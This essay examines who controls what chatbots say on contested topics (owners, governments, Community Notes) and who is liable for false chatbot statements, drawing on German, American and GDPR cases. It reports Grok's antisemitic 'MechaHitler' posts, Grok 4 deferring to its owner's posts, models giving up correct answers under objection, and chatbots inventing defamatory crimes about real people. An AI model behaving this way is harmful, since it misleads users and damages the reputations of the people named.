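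Another option is to ask users. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the instructions made many models seem more neutral and trustworthy. Asking users is useful for tone and questions of value, but less so for factual questions, because a teacher who believes in learning styles may well feel that an accurate answer is slanted.

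The 2025 scores are for models the companies have since replaced. Anthropic kept the same standard when preparing for the 2026 US midterms, training Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and rigor. All the original tests focused on American politics. Anthropic's test also scored only one reply at a time, so a chatbot that gradually gives in during an argument could still do well on it.

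### Grok and its owner

In June 2025, a user on X asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent in the United States since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly. Elon Musk, who owned X and had founded xAI, Grok's developer, replied that this was "objectively false" and that Grok was "parroting legacy media". He added that he was working on it.

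Musk was in effect alleging a majority-driven error. Such errors exist, and an owner is well placed to fix them, since staff and raters may share the sources' assumptions and a committee may avoid a difficult subject. If chatbots had existed in 1984, an owner who found Marshall and Warren convincing could have changed the answer about the cause of ulcers in an afternoon.

But Musk's reply offered no evidence that Grok was wrong. Most published counts of deaths in political attacks supported its answer, although the totals depend on which attacks count as political and which years you include.

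Later that month, Musk said xAI would use a new version of Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then train on the result. He also asked people on X to send in politically incorrect but true statements for training.

Some of what happened next is visible in Grok's instructions, which xAI had been publishing since May on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It started doing so after Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which the company blamed on an unauthorized change to the instructions. On July 4, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. On July 6, new lines appeared in the published file, including instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated.

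On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims from Grok's instructions. In an apology four days later, the company instead blamed a code change that had reactivated old instructions for about 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, which xAI said led it to imitate extremist users. That explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much each set of instructions contributed.

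xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on July 9. When users asked for its opinion on subjects such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. According to xAI, the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk thought. If that account is right, Grok deferred to its owner without being instructed to. xAI then instructed it to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

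In another exchange that week, a user asked Grok about the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it named misinformation. Musk apologized for the "idiotic" response and promised to fix it. The next day, Grok's answer was low fertility, which Musk had been warning about for years. Evidence can't prove either answer correct the way it can settle a date or a death toll. Musk had replaced one contestable opinion with his own, and users who asked the question then got his opinion from a chatbot that seemed to be answering independently.

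The changes didn't move every answer in Musk's direction. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok and found that more than half of the answers had moved to the right by July 11, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. In November, Grok 4 got 96% on Anthropic's test of whether a chatbot treats the two sides alike across 150 topics. A chatbot can do well on that test while its owner still decides what it says about the few topics he notices.

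An owner can act faster than anyone else, and hardly anyone inside the company can refuse, so the chatbot improves only if that one person happens to be right.

### A government as the customer

Governments have authority over every provider in their territory, and voters or courts can sometimes overrule them. But governments can also be the worst deciders, as when the Chinese state controls what DeepSeek's app says about Tiananmen. The United States and the European Union have chosen less direct methods.

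On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that applies to language models federal agencies buy. The US Constitution's protection of free speech would make it hard for the government to dictate a private chatbot's political answers, but as a customer the government has more freedom to choose what it buys.

The order sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

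The best argument for the order is that an agency needs accurate tools, and some models had failed in obvious ways. The order cites one that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders, when asked for pictures. It also criticizes a model's answer that misgendering someone would be wrong even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI agrees with the administration on at least that question. Its Model Spec includes almost the same one, whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and marks "Yes" as the right answer.

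The truth-seeking principle would also count against a popular myth like learning styles. The neutrality principle is more worrying, because DEI is the only dogma it names. The order's description of DEI includes unconscious bias and systemic racism. These concepts combine value judgments with testable claims, such as the claim that courts are more likely to sentence Black people than White people to death for similar crimes. A provider that wants to keep its contract has a reason to be vague about the evidence, whatever the evidence shows. A later administration could name a different dogma and keep the rest of the wording.

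The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance is milder than the order's title suggests. Agencies must ask vendors for documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and a way for employees to report answers that break the two principles. They may also ask about training, standing instructions and bias test results. The guidance gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It doesn't list approved answers, so much depends on how each agency interprets "neutral". A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and, under the order, may also have to pay for shutting the system down.

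The order doesn't cover the chatbots that private customers use. But Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed* reports a prediction that changes companies make for the government will reach those products too. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their neutrality tests in the months between the order and the guidance, without mentioning the order.

### A government as the regulator

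The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. This puts it in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, and ChatGPT averaged 159.1 million in the six months to March 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May counts 28 services in this tier, including the forum Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox, which the Commission added on the same day.

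The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) explains that the new duties include assessing and reducing "systemic risks". The Act's list covers the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public debate, public health, children and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. Providers must pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) adds that OpenAI could be fined for breaches such as failing to remove illegal content. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

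OpenAI has four months from August 31 to comply. PPC Land (2026) gives the deadline as the end of December 2026, while Slaughter and May and Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* give January 2027. The two dates probably refer to the same deadline, since the four months end at the turn of the year.

The law mostly regulates how a company deals with risks, so no official has to rule on whether learning styles are real. Most popular myths probably matter too little to count as systemic risks. Wrong voting deadlines are more likely to qualify, particularly if a chatbot gives them more often in one language than in another, as the American tests found with Spanish. An auditor could ask whether OpenAI had looked for that problem and whether its fix had worked, but no individual user can demand an answer.

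A company facing a large fine may remove too much. If an unorthodox medical claim might be harmful but might also be right, as with one of the 50 treatments in the earlier example, leaving it out is the safer choice for the provider. OpenAI also has to assess the risk of excessive removal, because freedom of expression is on the same list, but a missing view is much harder to notice than a harmful answer. The outcome will depend largely on whether the Commission takes both kinds of failure equally seriously. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the open questions to be answered only as the Commission begins supervising the service.

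### The public and Community Notes

X's Community Notes is the best-known attempt to let the public decide. Volunteers write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

X has published the algorithm that decides this. It predicts how each person will rate each note:

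rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline is the same for every rating, and leniency adjusts for raters who like nearly everything. Each rater and each note has a viewpoint, which is a positive or negative number. If the two viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating rises. The program works out the viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without any information about anyone's politics. A note's quality is the part of its appeal that viewpoint can't explain, and it largely determines whether the note appears.

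Suppose there are 70 raters on one side and 30 on the other. Note A pleases all of the 70 and none of the 30, while note B pleases 65% of each side. In a simple vote, A wins by 70 to 65. For the model, set the baseline and leniency to zero and place the two sides at +1 and −1. If q is a note's quality and v is its viewpoint, then for note A

q + v = 1 and q − v = 0

which gives q = 0.5 and v = 0.5. For note B, q + v and q − v both equal 0.65, so q is 0.65 and v is zero. The model picks B by 0.65 to 0.5.

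In this simplified version, quality is just the average of the two sides' approval rates, so it makes no difference how large each side is. Two more notes show what that means for true statements:

| Note | Approval among the 70 | Approval among the 30 | Votes | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pleases one side only | 100% | 0% | 70 | 0.50 |
| B: fairly popular with both | 65% | 65% | 65 | 0.65 |
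| C: true, but unwelcome to the larger side | 20% | 90% | 41 | 0.55 |
| D: corrects a myth that both sides believe | 10% | 10% | 10 | 0.10 |

The result depends on putting zero halfway between the two sides. If the program put the 70 raters at +0.3 and the 30 at −0.7, so that the average rater was at zero, note A's quality would be 0.7 and it would win again. The real program makes this less likely by penalizing large quality scores five times as heavily as large viewpoint scores, so it tends to attribute one-sided support to viewpoint. It also estimates a baseline and shrinks the scores, so you can't compare the table's figures with X's threshold of 0.40.

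Note C illustrates the main objection to Community Notes. If only one side accepts a true statement, the program can hardly distinguish it from a partisan slogan and never shows the note, so the people who reject a fact can effectively veto the note. The system works best on plain mistakes, such as an old photograph with a false date, that people on both sides will recognize once somebody points them out.

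The notes that do appear are often accurate. In 2024, researchers checked 205 of them about Covid vaccines and judged about 97% to be accurate. But most notes never appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined more than 1.7 million notes written up to early 2025 and found that over 90% had never been shown to the public. Some of those were surely wrong or unnecessary, so the figure doesn't measure how many accurate notes go unshown. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, measured this more directly. It looked at 283 misleading posts about the US election for which someone had written an accurate note, and found that X wasn't showing the note to all users on 74% of them.

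Since July 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes, while people still rate them. The programs could write notes faster and cover posts that volunteers overlook. AI can also draft wording that both sides will accept. In a 2024 experiment, researchers had a language model combine existing notes into new ones, and participants preferred its best versions to the best human notes about 75% of the time. But a program that learns to please both sides might leave out whatever one side dislikes, including facts. And if raters check an AI-written note by asking a chatbot, both AIs may make the same mistake.

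Community Notes can correct a chatbot's answer only when the answer is public, as Grok's replies on X are. For private chats, a provider could apply the calculation Community Notes uses to users' ratings instead of simply averaging them. That would stop a 70% majority from automatically imposing its preferred answer on everyone else.

The public's decision also lasts only as long as the owner respects it. In February 2025, Musk complained that governments and the media were gaming Community Notes and said he was working on a fix.

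### One dispute and four deciders

Under OpenAI's rules, whether the left or the right has been more violent since 2016 is a factual question, so the chatbot should report the published counts and explain how the definitions affect them. That is probably the best answer available, but a user who distrusts the company has no particular reason to accept its choice of counts. Musk, who owns Grok, rejected its answer to the same question and said he was working on it.

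The US order's truth-seeking principle supports much the same answer as OpenAI's rules, although an official who disliked that answer could call it partisan. EU regulators could ask whether the provider had checked that its chatbot wasn't misleading people about politics, and wouldn't need to choose an answer themselves. Their questions might lead to a better answer in a year or two.

A Community Note that cited the counts would probably please one side and annoy the other, so X's users might never see it. A note that listed what each count includes would have a better chance of being shown, because both sides could accept it without agreeing on who is worse.

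Whoever decides also has to keep checking for new data. In September 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported more left-wing than far-right attacks in the first half of that year. This doesn't contradict the earlier counts of deaths since 2016, because the numbers were small and covered only a few months, but a good answer would now include both findings.

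## Who is answerable for a false statement, in argument and in law

If a newspaper prints a false statement, people can demand that its publisher justify or correct it, and a court may order the publisher to pay for the harm. The publisher is answerable for the statement. A company that offers a chatbot can make an excuse that newspapers can't:

1. The chatbot repeats what its sources say.
2. The company did not write the statement.
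3. Users know that chatbots make mistakes.

Therefore, the company isn't answerable when the statement is false.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people often have to answer for things they merely pass on. If you tell the whole street that a neighbor is a thief, you can't excuse yourself by naming the person who told you. US defamation law generally treats someone who repeats a damaging falsehood like the person who said it first.

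The first premise is false for invented errors, which appear in none of the chatbot's sources. It is roughly true of majority-driven errors, but it leaves out that the provider chose the training text and the raters, and built or picked the search engine. Someone who passes on a rumor usually has less say over what they hear.

### Nobody wrote the sentence

The best defense of the second premise is still a 2004 paper on learning machines by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which means they know how it will behave and can change that. The maker of an ordinary machine knows how it should behave and answers for defects, while the operator answers for misuse. But a learning machine changes with experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded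 that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

Chatbots fit this description only in part. No engineer can predict every sentence a chatbot will write, but the numbers inside the model stay fixed while people use it, so the provider can test it before release and withdraw it afterward. The provider can also predict roughly how often it will be wrong, just as a company that doesn't inspect its jam jars can expect some to contain glass without knowing which ones. Kalai and colleagues' proof about birthdays gives a minimum rate of invented answers before anyone asks a question.

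Deborah Johnson replied to Matthias in 2015 that a responsibility gap opens only if people let it. They can decide in advance who will answer for a machine, or refuse to release one that nobody is willing to answer for. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no gap, because holding people responsible includes more than blaming them for what they controlled. We can also ask them for reasons or expect them to put things right.

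Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, also writing in 2021, divided the problem into four gaps. Applied to a chatbot's false statement, they are roughly these:

- **Culpability:** nobody did anything blameworthy.
- **Moral accountability:** nobody can explain why the chatbot gave that answer.
- **Public accountability:** no official or company has to explain it to the public.
- **Active responsibility:** nobody sees it as their job to prevent the next one.

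The culpability gap may be real the first time a chatbot says something false about a stranger. It closes once the stranger sends the company proof, because the company then knows about the statement and can act. The company can close the last two gaps whether or not anyone was to blame, by explaining its errors and making someone responsible for reducing them. The second premise is therefore true, but it is a much weaker excuse than it seems.

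### A warning that some answers are wrong

ChatGPT displays a short notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice is accurate, but it doesn't identify which statements are wrong.

The warning can help a teacher who looks up an invented study, but not one who checks a popular falsehood such as learning styles, because most of what she finds will confirm it.

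Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, use the term *careless speech* for answers that sound plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Unlike disinformation, careless speech involves no intent to deceive. It includes misleading omissions as well as invented facts. Any one answer may do very little damage, but Wachter and colleagues worry that millions of slightly wrong answers could gradually make shared knowledge less accurate and more uniform.

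Nobody has measured such a decline, but the prediction does expose a weakness in the third premise. A teacher who has read the chatbot's warning might be said to accept the risk of being misled, but her pupils have not read it or accepted that risk.

### The Munich ruling

In January 2026, people who searched Google for the German bookseller Verlagshaus24 and the word *Betrugsmasche* (scam) saw an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the search results. It began by confirming that the company was "known for dubious business practices". Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), issued on May 28, shows that Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to the company's name.

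The overviews linked the bookseller to two companies it had no connection with. They contained claims that the bookseller lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name to avoid identification, along with advice for readers on what to do about it. The first cited source was a law firm's article that never mentioned the bookseller or its owner, a publishing house with 12 brands.

The owner and one of its subsidiaries complained on February 2, by lawyer's letter and by email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10 a search still produced a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. At some point the overviews changed, and new versions included a warning not to confuse the bookseller with the dubious company.

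The court issued an interim injunction, which can be granted quickly without a full trial. It ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The texts had already disappeared, but the judges noted that Google had not signed a binding promise and that its system might produce them again.

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, had ruled in 2018 that search engines had to act only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. It reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines and that they couldn't check every page they listed. Google relied on that decision, but the Munich judges gave several reasons why it didn't cover AI Overviews. Google's statements were all invented errors or, at best, unproven, so a further question is which of those reasons would still apply if the linked pages had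 contained the same falsehoods.

| The court's reason | If the linked pages had contained the falsehood |
|---|---|
| The overview used its own words and its own structure | Still holds, except perhaps for an attributed quotation |
| None of the linked pages connected the bookseller with the two companies | Fails |
| Google introduced the AI, and only Google can influence its algorithms | Still holds |
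| Google could have compared the overview with the linked pages | Fails, because they would have matched |
| People can use the internet without AI Overviews | Still holds |
| Readers may take a self-contained answer at face value | Still holds |
| The publishers had nobody else to sue | Mostly fails, because they could have sued the websites |

The judges put the most weight on the second reason, and the fourth matters most in practice. Comparing an answer with its sources tests whether the chatbot reported them faithfully, so it would catch nearly every error the chatbot made up but none of the errors it repeated because most sources make them.

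Munich Regional Court I did consider one group of statements that might have come from sources. Google submitted customer reviews complaining about poor service and paid subscriptions that never arrived. The court replied that reviews by unknown users don't prove anything, that Google hadn't shown that anyone had checked them, and that Google had adopted the claims by putting them in its own words. Under German law, whoever makes a factual claim that damages someone's reputation has to prove it. By that standard, a thousand sources that repeat one another are no better than one.

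But the standard applies only to claims that damage a reputation. Google also stated in one overview that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency, and they asked the court to stop it from repeating the claim. The court refused. It thought working with such an agency was too ordinary to harm a company's reputation, so the publishers had to prove the claim false, and they hadn't.

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges answered with a rule from German press law about people who read only the front page. If a headline makes sense by itself, a newspaper can't defend it by pointing to a correct article inside. The judges added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. That is a good reply to the third premise, since a company can hardly advertise an answer as a way to save time and then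 blame users for not checking it.

The court classed the sentence about dubious business practices as an opinion because it mixed facts with a judgment. German law protects even unreasonable opinions, but the court ruled against this one because its factual basis was false. The judges also gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it expressed nobody's conviction. If other courts agree, a chatbot's unpopular opinion about a company will have less protection than the same opinion from a person, although users who hold that opinion remain free to state it.

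### Do other German courts agree?

A regional court in Aachen followed the Munich court within four months. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor who had left his post as a professor at a university hospital. On August 28, 2026, a colleague told him that Google's AI Mode, which answers questions at greater length, was saying he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits. All of this concerned a different former professor. He wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act, and a lawyer's warning on September 15 did not change that. The court banned the statements on September 24.

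The Aachen judges held that Google could easily have found that the statements were false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. That may be right in this case, but it is a poor general method because many models abandon right answers when somebody objects. An AI's agreement with a complaint therefore doesn't confirm it. Comparing the text with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is much safer when the AI has invented the false statement.

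Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees the German courts converging. In September 2025, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a statement a chatbot had made up. The higher regional court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a false AI overview could be unlawful because it might hinder competition. But PPC Land reports that the surgeon who brought the case lost because the overview turned out not to be false.

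LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, took a different view four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume company had objected that Google's AI named cheaper imitations of the company's brands. The judges held that an ordinary user recognizes such a text as a summary of other people's pages and doesn't expect Google to write content of its own. In their view, third-party publications determine the answer, and Google doesn't steer it.

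The Berlin and Munich decisions are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. The Berlin judges had to decide whether Google was using a trademark in its own advertising, and a company can be answerable for a falsehood without advertising anything. The perfume company had also made clear that it wasn't complaining that Google failed to act after being notified. But the two courts disagree about how people read these summaries. Both reasoned about an imagined average user, and asking real users how they read the summaries would be more useful.

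The Berlin court's reasoning in effect accepts the excuse's first premise. It would protect Google most when a false statement is common, because the sources then determine the answer. Its weak point is the claim that Google has no influence on which sources the AI uses. The court meant that nothing suggested Google was favoring its advertisers, but Google still designs the ranking that determines which pages the AI reads.

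There is a practical argument for the Berlin approach. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement could lead companies to restrict too much. That matters for minority views, because a company facing many complaints might remove accurate criticism along with the false kind. (The EU's decision to classify ChatGPT as a search engine also fits the Berlin view better than the Munich one.)

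Google told The Decoder that it disagreed with the Munich judgment and planned to appeal, because the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). No appeal ruling has overturned the judgment so far. Digital Policy Alert's case tracker, *Germany*, lists the injunction as in force, and the official text, LG München I (2026), did not mention an appeal at the end of August. The Federal Court of Justice may rule first in the Hamm case, though under a different law.

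### Two American cases

German courts can ban a statement without finding that anyone was at fault. In the United States, people who sue for defamation usually want damages, and they have to prove fault. A private person generally has to show at least negligence, meaning the speaker took less care than a reasonable person would. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the likelihood that it was.

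Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in 2023. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a gun-rights group's lawsuit, and ChatGPT replied that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from the group. Walters had nothing to do with the case. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

On fault, Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been less careful than a reasonable company in its position. He argued in effect that it was negligent to release a system known to make things up. The judge thought accepting this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. She also treated Walters as a public figure and found no sign of actual malice.

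The disclaimers' effect depended on the reader. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and during the conversation ChatGPT had responded that it couldn't open the journalist's link. He also had access to the real lawsuit, soon worked out that the answer was false, and never published it. The judge concluded that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. That reasoning applies less well to someone who asks about learning styles and has no original document to compare with the answer.

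Walters hadn't asked OpenAI for a correction before he sued, so he couldn't recover punitive damages under Georgia law. He also hadn't suffered any financial loss.

On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google. Starbuck says that Google's chatbot Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for executing him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

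Starbuck has two ways to prove fault. The first is notice, since he says the false statements continued after he told Google about them. A company that keeps publishing a statement after learning it is false is much closer to actual malice than one that never knew. He also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI, which he says he learned from the chatbot itself. Judge Adams wrote that it was too early to rule out that an AI could review and understand its own programming. At trial, the chatbot's explanation of its own behavior would be weak evidence, because it is another generated answer and can also be invented.

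Google's defense resembles the third premise. When Starbuck sued, a spokesperson said that such errors were a well-known problem that the company disclosed and worked to reduce, and that a creative enough user could get a chatbot to say something misleading. The point about creative users is reasonable when a user deliberately provokes the false answer. A Munich copyright ruling published by Gesetze Bayern (2025) drew the line in about the right place. Under that ruling, the operators of a language model are answerable for what it writes in reply to simple requests, but responsibility can shift to a user who provokes the result.

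The two American rulings are compatible. Judge Adams had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true and decide only whether they would amount to defamation, and she relied on ordinary precedents. Walters got past the same stage in January 2024 but lost sixteen months later, once there was evidence to examine. Starbuck could still lose for similar reasons, including Google's disclaimers.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a stronger claim to damages than either man, because it says customers canceled contracts after Google's AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

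All of these cases concern errors that the chatbot invented. A company would probably have a stronger defense under American law if its chatbot repeated a common falsehood about someone. Many states excuse a newspaper that reprints a story from a reputable news agency if it had no reason to doubt the story, since relying on such a source isn't negligent. A chatbot provider could make the same argument about a claim that appeared in dozens of respectable publications. It might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. It is unsettled whether that law covers text that a chatbot composes, but the argument is stronger when the chatbot stays close to someone else's words.

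### A man falsely called a murderer

European data protection law offers a remedy that doesn't require proof of reputational harm or fault. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organizations that handle personal data must keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. People can demand that false data about them be corrected. If the organization refuses, they can complain to a regulator, which can order a correction and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

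Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years. The answer also correctly gave his hometown and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. The case is now with the Irish regulator, because OpenAI has its European base in Dublin.

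OpenAI's newer models search the web when someone asks about a person, and noyb accepts that ChatGPT has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. It complains that the false information might still be inside the model. In an earlier case about a public figure's birthday, noyb reported that OpenAI had offered to block the wrong date but said it couldn't correct it. Methods for editing single facts in a model are still unreliable.

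It's unclear whether an invented statement is personal data. No file at OpenAI recorded that Holmen had killed anyone. The model generated the claim when he asked, using probabilities learned from text about other people. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people can't use their GDPR rights against the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, was more cautious later that year, saying that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators must examine each one.

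This dispute may matter less to Holmen than it seems, because even the Hamburg authority accepts that a chatbot's *answers* can contain personal data. The GDPR covers any information that relates to an identifiable person, and an answer that gives his name, his town and the number of his children clearly does. False information must also count, or nobody could use the right to have false data corrected. It is harder to say what counts as a correction when there is no record to change. A reliable block on the false claim would probably satisfy most people in Holmen's position, but noyb wants OpenAI to change the model as well.

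How accurate data must be also depends on what it is for. The UK's data protection regulator has said that a model sold for writing fiction doesn't need to be as accurate as one sold as a source of information, provided the developer makes the difference clear to users. This gives the disclaimer a more sensible role than the third premise does, because a company that wants to limit its duty has to sell a different product and can't just add small print to an information service.

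The GDPR would work just as well when a chatbot repeats an error that most sources make about a living person. If every newspaper named the wrong man as a murderer, he could still demand that a chatbot stop repeating it. But Holmen's case under the GDPR has moved slowly. The doctor in Aachen used German personality rights instead and got a court order in less than four weeks.

### Falsehoods without a victim

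The publishers, the doctor, Walters, Starbuck and Holmen could all point to a false statement about themselves, but popular falsehoods usually aren't about anyone who could bring a claim. A chatbot that says Vikings wore horned helmets defames no living person, and neither the GDPR nor American defamation law protects the dead. A few countries, including Germany and France, make it a crime to deny the Holocaust, but those laws cover one particular falsehood, which most people don't believe.

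The learning-styles myth has victims in a loose sense, since teachers spend time on it that they could use better. No pupil could show how much she lost, or that she lost it because of a chatbot. The same is true of many false beliefs about health. Suppose a chatbot tells people that antibiotics cure colds, and some take antibiotics they don't need, which helps resistant bacteria spread. If a stranger dies years later of an infection that the drugs no longer treat, nobody could trace the death to the chatbot's answer.

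Even when bad information injures a particular person, courts have been reluctant to treat it as a defective product. An Austrian newspaper once recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction and sued. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice and not in the physical newspaper. An American court had reached a similar result in 1991, in a case about two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms.

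The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, cover software, including AI, but not information as such. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot's answer is the software operating, rather than information that comes with it, and no court has settled this. If that argument succeeds, it will help people who can prove an injury, but it won't help correct errors that injure no one, such as one about the Vikings.

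The excuse's first premise is true of errors that repeat a majority view, but not of invented ones. Existing legal remedies cover many invented errors but very few popular falsehoods.

### Suits on behalf of the public

A state can sue without waiting for a victim to come forward. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

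The allegation about medical advice is the most relevant to popular falsehoods. If a chatbot endorsed a dangerous folk remedy because many people believe in it, an attorney general could use that as evidence even if no single user could prove an injury. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

The suits against OpenAI are mainly about what the company said about its product. A false answer counts against the company if it makes the company's promise of safety misleading. Few people would call a wrong answer about learning styles or Vikings unsafe, so the suits hardly apply to such errors. They also give providers a reason to promise less. A company that told everyone its chatbot was unreliable would be harder to sue for deception, even if the chatbot kept repeating the same myths to its users.

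### A duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues searched EU human rights law and the EU's rules on AI, online platforms and product liability for an existing duty that would cover careless speech, but found only limited duties that apply to particular sectors. They therefore propose a new duty for providers to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth. They base it on the duties of scientists, teachers, archivists and librarians. They also draw on a 2013 German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible for defamatory autocomplete suggestions once it knew about them. The Munich judges discussed the same case and decided that AI Overviews went well beyond it.

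A duty of this kind would fill the gap, because a provider could breach it without harming anyone in particular. But someone would have to decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues want this done through open, democratic processes rather than privately by companies. That is attractive for contested subjects, but a vote is a bad way to identify a popular falsehood. An assembly of ordinary citizens would need to hear from people who know the experiments on learning styles before it could do better than the chatbot on that subject.

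Fining false statements would also risk suppressing minority views that turn out to be right, because it would reward repeating whatever the authorities currently accept. In 1984, such fines would probably have kept answers about stomach ulcers from mentioning bacteria as a cause.

A duty to act with care would probably work better than a duty to get every sentence right. A librarian isn't liable for every error on the shelves, but she is expected to choose books carefully and take well-founded complaints seriously. A provider could similarly be required to state how strong the evidence for a claim is, investigate when someone gives a good reason to doubt it, and publish its findings. Under such a duty in 1984, Marshall and Warren could have sent a provider their results, and the provider would have had to examine the evidence about the bacteria before replying.
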